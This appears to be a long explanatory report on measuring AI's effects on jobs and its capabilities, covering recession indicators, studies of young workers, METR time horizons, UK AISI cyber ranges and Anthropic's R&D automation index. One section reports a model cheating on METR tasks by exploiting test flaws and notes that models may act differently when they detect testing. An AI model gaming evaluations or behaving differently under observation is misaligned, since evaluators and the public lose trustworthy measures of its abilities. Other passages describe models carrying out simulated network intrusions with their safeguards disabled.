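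The signal was a false alarm about a recession, although hiring had slowed. A warning can look false afterwards if it prompts action that prevents a recession, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by half a point in September 2024. But rate cuts usually take many months to affect employment, and the indicator was already falling that autumn. Under Sahm's original proposal, the signal would have triggered roughly $200 billion in payments.

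The rule has also had only two real tests. It matched every US recession since the early 1970s, but Sahm already knew most of that history when she chose the threshold. The tests since then came in 2020, when a pandemic had closed much of the economy and nobody needed an indicator to spot a recession, and in 2024.

### Revised payrolls and a missing month

The monthly count of jobs comes from a survey of employers. Once a year, in a benchmark revision, BLS corrects the count against unemployment-insurance tax records, which cover nearly all jobs but take months to arrive. The revision for March 2024 lowered the count by 598,000 jobs, and the one for March 2025 lowered it by 862,000.

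The second of these corrections was only about 0.5% of total employment, but it erased about half of the roughly 1.8 million jobs that employers had appeared to add over the year to March 2025. A small error in the level of employment can be a very large error in its change, which is what people watching for a downturn look at. The overstatement began to build in April 2024. BLS published its first estimate of it seventeen months later, in September 2025, and the final figure in February 2026.

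Data missed during a government shutdown sometimes cannot be recovered. The United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948. The rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), which asks households about work during one particular week of the month, and the October interviews did not take place because the federal government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November. BLS could collect October payroll figures afterwards from employers' records, but it judged that it could not do the same for the household survey, which relies on people's memories. The Sahm rule uses three-month averages of the unemployment rate, so it could not be calculated in the usual way for October, November or December.

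### A new question about AI

On 17 November 2025, five days after the shutdown ended, the Census Bureau changed the question about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The old question asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", so a shop that used a chatbot to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. The new question covers use in any business function. According to EIG, a Washington think tank, 10% of firms said yes to the old question in September and 17.3% said yes to the new one in November.

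AI use had grown by 68% in the year before the change, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), which implies a doubling time of about sixteen months. Joining the two figures would wrongly suggest a doubling time of two and a half months. The new series has risen slowly since. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives 19.8% for early May 2026, 2.5 points above the first reading.

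The two definitions belong in separate series, as with Hubei's COVID-19 counts. Asking some firms both questions for a few months would be even better, because it would measure how much of the difference comes from the wording.

The broader question is nevertheless an improvement. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) describes a supplement, introduced with the question, that covers 15 business functions, including marketing, finance and customer service. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a later Census working paper based on the supplement, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year and that these firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms use AI more.

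Estimates of AI adoption vary with who is surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of 18% for late 2025 with two others. About 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work, and a survey of senior managers estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI in some form. All three could be roughly right, since the person answering for a firm may not count it as using AI if only a few employees do. Non-response adds further uncertainty. The National Academies give a response rate of about 10% for an earlier AI supplement, and firms that ignore a government survey may differ from those that answer.

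### The gap among young workers

The number of firms using AI is a poor guide to whether AI is causing job losses. The best-known evidence that it may be comes from a Stanford University paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, a payroll provider. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees. They rank occupations by how many tasks a language model could help with, divide the occupations into five groups and compare employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

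Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

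About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the comparison group, so it does not mean that a fifth of these jobs disappeared. If young people who could not find exposed jobs took less exposed ones, each of them widened the gap twice, by making the exposed group smaller and the comparison group larger. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%.

The headline numbers from successive versions of the study also do not form a series, because the method changed. The first version reported 13% and the next 16%, both statistically adjusted for what was happening at each firm. The August 2026 version switched to the simpler comparison, which gives 15% for July 2025 and 19% for June 2026. By this measure, the gap widened by four points in eleven months. KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) still reported 16% six days after the new version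 appeared.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues are candid about the weaknesses, and some are serious:

- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated decline in the most exposed group, from 18% to 9%, and leaves it only weakly significant. The adjustment may go too far, however, if AI replaces precisely what colleges teach.
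- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. By late 2022 they were back at their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs. A simple return to normal should have stopped there, but the decline continued.
- **Coverage.** ADP's clients are larger than the average firm. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the payroll sample but only about 2 in the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey, where it was not distinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They disagree most on education, health and public administration.

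The Census survey is an imperfect check on the payroll study because the bureau had revised its population weights to count migrants better. Without the weights, the survey's gap is nearly 5 points. The payroll study is therefore good evidence of a real shift in white-collar hiring, but it doesn't reliably show the size of that shift across the country.

### No spike in graduate unemployment

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for effects of AI on unemployment, using CPS interviews with people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. Unemployment in this group had not spiked, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. According to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή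 νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, the rate for the three months was 7.3%, higher than a year before but within the normal range.

Graduate unemployment in summer is best compared with earlier summers, because graduates enter the labour market together, which raises their unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points each summer. Jacobs reports in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted* that the rate among graduates aged 20 to 24 rose from 4.4% in April 2025 to 9.3% in August. Someone unaware of the seasonal pattern could mistake that rise for a collapse in the job market.

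Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom the official rate excludes. Including them made the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase in 2026.

The study's main weakness is that its sample is small, since few CPS respondents are recent graduates. If the sample included 1,500 recent graduates in the labour force over a summer, a measured rate of 7.3% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.3 points, so a real rise of one point could easily go unnoticed. A gradual deterioration since 2022 would also be partly hidden, because those years form the baseline.

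The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café is not counted as unemployed, but the programming job she did not get is part of the payroll gap. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that 42% of recent graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, meaning they held jobs that do not normally need a degree. That is high, but the share was also around 40% for long periods before ChatGPT.

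*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), another study of CPS data, does find some harm. It estimates that unemployment among graduates in more exposed occupations rose by 0.55 percentage points. But the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so this estimate excludes graduates who have never had one.

### Remote work as the rival explanation

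Even where young workers have clearly lost ground, AI may not be the cause. Working from home spread a little earlier than AI, through mostly the same occupations. It makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn, which gives employers a reason to prefer experienced staff.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested the two explanations against each other using 243 million hires from online résumés and 407 million job advertisements. The data cover the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of hires going to junior workers. In a model that included both, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

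Most jobs that a model could help with can also be done from home. The correlation between the two exposures is 0.77, so few occupations can be used to separate their effects. When two explanations overlap this much, estimates tend to favor the one that is measured better. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that only implausibly large errors in the AI measure could produce their result. Their outcome is the share of juniors, which can fall because firms hire more senior people as well as because they hire fewer juniors, and their data end in 2025.

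Brynjolfsson and colleagues added the same remote-work measure to their payroll data and got a different result. The decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs shrank only from 18% to 15%. Since both teams used the same measure, the difference probably comes from the data or from how each team defines a junior worker.

Remote work probably accounts for much of the early decline in junior hiring, and AI for some of what came later, but no study has yet measured the split convincingly. Harvard economist David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. A New York Fed analysis, summarised by The Daily Upside, attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. But remote work spread mostly in 2020 and 2021, so it is a less natural explanation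 for a gap that was still widening in June 2026. It also does not obviously explain why young workers lost the most ground where AI automates tasks.

### Proposals for faster measurement

The payroll gap widened by about a third of a point a month, so a two-month delay in the data hides less than one point. Delay is therefore not the main difficulty at present, but that would change if employers began replacing workers much faster. The Stanford group now updates its main results every month on a public dashboard. Official surveys could not easily do the same, because their monthly samples of young workers in particular occupations are too small.

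Other proposals would require employers to report AI-related job losses. Federal law already requires larger firms to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and in March 2025 New York State added a box to its notice form for layoffs caused by automation. By early 2026 no company had ticked it. In 2025, though, employers nationwide publicly blamed AI for about 55,000 job cuts, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Neither number reliably measures AI's effect on jobs, because a company may please investors by crediting AI for its savings but gains nothing by telling a labour department the same.

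The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs, and positions they chose not to fill because of AI, to the Department of Labor every quarter. The unfilled positions matter more, since the payroll study found that young workers were losing out through reduced hiring, and a count of layoffs alone could stay near zero while entry-level jobs disappeared. But managers often have several reasons for not advertising a post, and the bill would leave companies to judge whether AI was the main one.

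Records that do not require anyone to state a cause avoid this problem. Researchers in California already track unemployment-insurance claims by occupation. These data arrive quickly but miss graduates who have never held a job. The tax records used for benchmark revisions cover nearly every job, including first jobs, but in most states they do not list the worker's occupation. Adding occupations would let statisticians check the payroll findings against almost the whole workforce, though the figures would still arrive months late.

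## Capability tests that reached their limits in 2026

Tests of what AI models can do should give earlier warning than employment data, because they can detect an ability before anyone uses it. In 2026, however, the best models exceeded what two of the most closely watched tests could measure. On 8 May METR, an American research non-profit, added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons and noted that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The same month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Mythos Preview had solved all the longest tasks in its main set of hacking tests. Both organisations could tell that the model was better than its predecessors, but not by how much.

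A lot of forecasting depends on METR's chart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon refers to human working time, not to how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

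1. **Time people on each task.** METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that limits the influence of one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
2. **Run the model.** The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores most of the results automatically.
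3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The logarithm makes the step from one hour to two count the same as the step from ten to twenty.
4. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

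success rate at length t = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half. For 80%, (t ÷ h)^b has to equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/b).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two points imply that *b* is about 0.6, which fixes the rest of the curve:

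| Time a person needs | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The 70-minute figure is the relevant one for a company that wants to hand over work without checking all of it, but even that may overstate what the model can do. METR times people who have no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the code would need less time.

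### Why the estimate widens at the top

The 95% confidence intervals for recent models are wide, and they became much wider in 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

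One cause is that success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that a small error in the success rate produces a large error in the horizon. If Opus 4.6's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, and the slope of the curve stayed the same, its horizon would be about 24 hours instead of 12.

Such errors are likely because so few of the tasks are long. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Six attempts at each would make 30 runs, but attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and failed every time on another third. The 30 runs therefore provide little more information than five independent observations. With five observations and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is 22 percentage points.

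Estimating the upper end of a horizon also requires tasks that the model fails. If a model solves nearly everything, curves that start to fall at different points beyond the longest task fit the data almost equally well. The test can then rule out low values but not high ones, which is why METR reported "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview. The interval for Mythos is narrower relative to the estimate than the one for Opus 4.6, but this is not a reason for more confidence, because METR calculates intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks it has, and resampling cannot account for harder tasks that it lacks.

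Adding long tasks narrows the intervals, but it also shifts the estimates. METR's first interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 1.8 to 20.4 hours, and METR said at the time that it had too few long tasks to trust the upper end. The narrower interval in the table comes from a larger set of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

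Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive. If three experts each try a 40-hour task, they spend three working weeks in total, and some may fail. The problem was clear before Mythos Preview reached the chart. On 2 April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

The chart also has gaps. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it does not test every model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026 but did not appear on the chart until 15 April, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still missing after the 8 May update. As of 6 October, METR had logged no further update to the page. If the longest time horizon doubles about every four months, it would have more than doubled between those two dates.

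### The growth rate is more reliable than the level

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses METR's later data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon since late 2024.

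These growth rates are more reliable than the horizons. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than other experts, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. As with steady under-reporting, an error that changes every horizon by the same proportion does not affect the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that grows with task length. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, its times for long tasks are shorter than typical experts would need, and recent progress was faster than it appears.

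A doubling of the time horizon may also mean different things at different points on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, but that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looked, but it gives less reason to doubt the recent growth, since all the leading models are now well past 30 minutes.

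### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Cheating here means exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR uses software to find suspicious runs, which several people then review.

The estimated time horizon is lower if cheated runs are scored as failures than if they are scored as successes. Neither rule is clearly right, because the model did not do the task but might have been able to if it had tried. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule shifts the estimate by about a year and a half of AI progress. METR itself did not consider the figures robust.

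Longer and less familiar tasks are likely to have more undiscovered flaws, so the problem of flawed tasks may get worse as testers extend their task sets. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### A doubling time that kept shrinking

AISI applies a similar method to hacking. It tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems, and reports the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Experts have timed over a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on estimates for the rest.

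In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or 5.9-fold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

The shorter estimate did not depend on any one model. Leaving out models one at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI said in May that it could not tell whether the two new models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It had too few long tasks to settle the question. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time.

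They managed this even though AISI allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable between models, but those results understate what the models could do for an attacker who used more tokens. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth task as well.

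AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. Its first two ranges had no active defenders, and the model started with access to the network. In the tests reported in May, Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could easily be luck.

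Mythos Preview was still being developed when AISI first tested it. The results reported in May came from a newer version than the one AISI had described in April, and only the newer version solved Cooling Tower. Even a tester with early access can therefore be measuring a model that its developer has already improved.

### Twenty months to recognise an acceleration

AISI's doubt about whether it was seeing a new trend is normal, as another measure shows. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a Capabilities Index. The index includes both easier and harder tests, so it can keep rising after models have mastered some of them. Epoch found that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. It based this finding on data up to December 2025, 20 months after growth sped up.

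This delay arose mostly because a change of slope takes time to show. Late reporting explains little of it, since most benchmark scores come out soon after a model does. If the index had been rising by 8 points a year, six months at the faster pace would have put the best model only 3.5 points above the old trend, and one unusually good release could have done the same. After 20 months the difference was nearly 12 points, which is much harder to attribute to a single model. An analyst who announced a new trend after every good release would have recognised this one sooner, but would also have raised false alarms.

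The same difficulty applies to the latest figures. Epoch puts growth since late 2024 at 14 points a year, while OpenAI, using its own version of the index, puts it at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Over fifteen months, these rates differ by only 3 points, and the two versions of the index may not match.

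Outsiders notice faster progress even later, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. METR concluded in a report of 5 November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had sped up from October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had seen results from unreleased models. The blogger Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the trend.

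### What the British government learned about Mythos Preview

AISI, part of the British government's science and technology department, tested Mythos Preview before release, so the government did not have to wait for a trend to emerge. In April 2026, AISI reported that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones from start to finish. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

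The government then warned businesses that AI models could find and exploit software weaknesses at unprecedented speed and scale. IoT Insider reports that the warning drew on AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model previously assessed". The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, published guidance on using AI models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

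By June the concern had spread to Britain's partners in the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that it called for a response from whole organisations and all of society.

Britain had almost no reporting delay for the first results, but only because it could test the model before release. A government without that access would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account or wait for outside tests. METR's estimate did not appear until 8 May, and it was only a lower bound. The response, however, consisted of warnings and advice that nobody had to follow.

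### A harder test, solved at the first attempt

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route through it. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its design. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

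On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had done so:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated fault. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

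The result is strong evidence of a large advance since April, but a model has again reached the test's maximum score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be less than 5%. The range cannot show whether the model would also solve something twice as hard. It also cannot show how much the model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, because a model that narrowly fails every time gets the same score as one that never comes close.

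Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests.
- Automated security software protected the network, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion.
- AISI had disabled one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates.
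- The network was small and did not use cloud services, unlike those of most organisations.

AISI also misconfigured the network, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, though they still had no login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do once inside a network than of whether they can get in.

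AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or human help could improve the models' results. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"* reports that AISI raised its forecasts throughout 2026 and that progress still exceeded them. Tests fall behind partly because they take so long to design. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 2.4-fold in the five months AISI needed to build Zero Energy.

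The NCSC responded the same day by telling organisations to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, and take old systems offline if they could not protect them. Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that none of the advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said the day before the results came out that AI had reached a "tipping point" and had promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

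### Whether a jump in test scores means a crisis

Some critics think these tests exaggerate what AI can do. Test tasks have complete instructions and answers that a program can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. OpenAI's agents, for example, complete only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result at Epoch, which gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two models at the top of its index.

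METR's newest measurements partly support the critics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

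In data from real work, the success rate can stay flat even as models improve, because people give better models harder tasks. OpenAI warns that changes in which tasks its staff delegate to models may have affected its figures.

The objection about tidy tasks is also weaker for hacking than for research. A model can cause a crisis by breaking into networks without good judgement about research. A stolen password either works or does not, so an attack has the clear success condition that benchmarks need. Developers can use the same kind of automatic check to train models by trial and error, and models have improved fastest in fields such as coding and mathematics, where such checks exist.

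Another objection is that a jump in capability may come from the software around a model instead of the model itself. In September 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how well they could break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap piece of supporting software then closed the gap. This undermines the idea that one model was uniquely dangerous, but it is not reassuring, because weaker and perhaps more widely available models already had much of the ability and the ranking missed it.

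A real attacker would have to get around the model's safeguards, find a way into the network and avoid detection by anyone monitoring it. The test left out these obstacles, which is the best argument against inferring a crisis from Zero Energy. Haigh said the result did not show that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But many organisations have no such team, and Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

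By December, recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department had also provided some evidence from outside the laboratory. Reports of such attacks show that attackers use AI, but they rarely show how much it contributed or whether attacks have become more frequent.

Under the cost-loss rule, a jump in test scores is enough to justify following the NCSC's advice, because most of that advice would also help against human attackers. A jump is weaker support for steps with serious downsides, such as halting a model's release, because the case for those depends on how well the model does against safeguards and live defenders. AISI plans to run a new version of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network, which would at least show whether the models can get in by themselves.

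## Company measures of automated AI research

Capability tests can only cover models that already exist. Data on how AI companies do their research could give earlier warning, because that research produces the next models. If AI takes over much of the work, each generation of models may help build the next one faster. But outsiders see very little of this work, because it happens in private code repositories, chat channels and data centres.

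Even when a company invites an outside assessor, the assessor may be able to publish only part of what it finds. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development (R&D). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

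### When faster research sustains itself

AI that speeds up research does not necessarily make progress accelerate, because discoveries also get harder to make. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modelled the balance between the two. In their main feedback loop, more capable models add to research effort, research effort produces more efficient algorithms, and better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computing power. Progress keeps accelerating without more staff or computing power if

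return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

Each term measures the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. The first is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Each doubling of efficiency has therefore required a doubling of research inputs to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

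A doubling of efficiency also adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by a little less than half, so the acceleration fades.

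The fourfold figure is probably too high, and staff productivity is only one part of research effort, so the true average may be well below 9%. But the gain per point could have risen recently even if the average is low. If the first 12 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, the gain over those last four would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The paper finds that the gain has been increasing and does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

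An acceleration could also be temporary. If a company's software uses half of what its chips can do, AI engineers can at most double its efficiency. There can also be a delay before a more capable system makes researchers more productive, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes in its model. If building and deploying a new AI model takes six months, it cannot have its full effect on research sooner, although better tools for existing models can help in the meantime.

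### How Anthropic's index works

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published the first results of a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic assessed the work from internal records, including Slack messages. The company used its own models to grade the work.

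Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached AL5. A person still decides the purpose of an AI-led task, so "leads" suggests more independence than the definition requires.

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months means a doubling time of less than 40 days. That pace cannot last, since two more doublings would take the share past 100%. The index may also have jumped because it counts tasks that reach a threshold. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all past it.

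Using Claude to grade Claude's work is a more serious weakness. If the grader mistook one in ten AL3 tasks for AL4 and made no other errors, the true share of AI-led work would be about 19%, not 26%. Switching to a new grading model could also create a false rise, as new case definitions did in Hubei, or hide a real one. The records could also mislead because they capture agents' work in detail but miss informal conversations between researchers.

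According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that companies have no standard method. As a simple check, outside researchers could grade a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's grades. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

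### More automation without faster progress

Anthropic's own alarm threshold is based on the speed of progress rather than on who does the work. It would be met if AI caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card, a document about a new model's abilities and risks, that this had not happened.

That is compatible with a sharp rise in the index. If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time and the other 74% had taken as long as before, research would have gone 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, the other 74% would also have had to take about a third less time. That is possible, since Claude collaborated on most of it, so a doubling is also compatible with the index.

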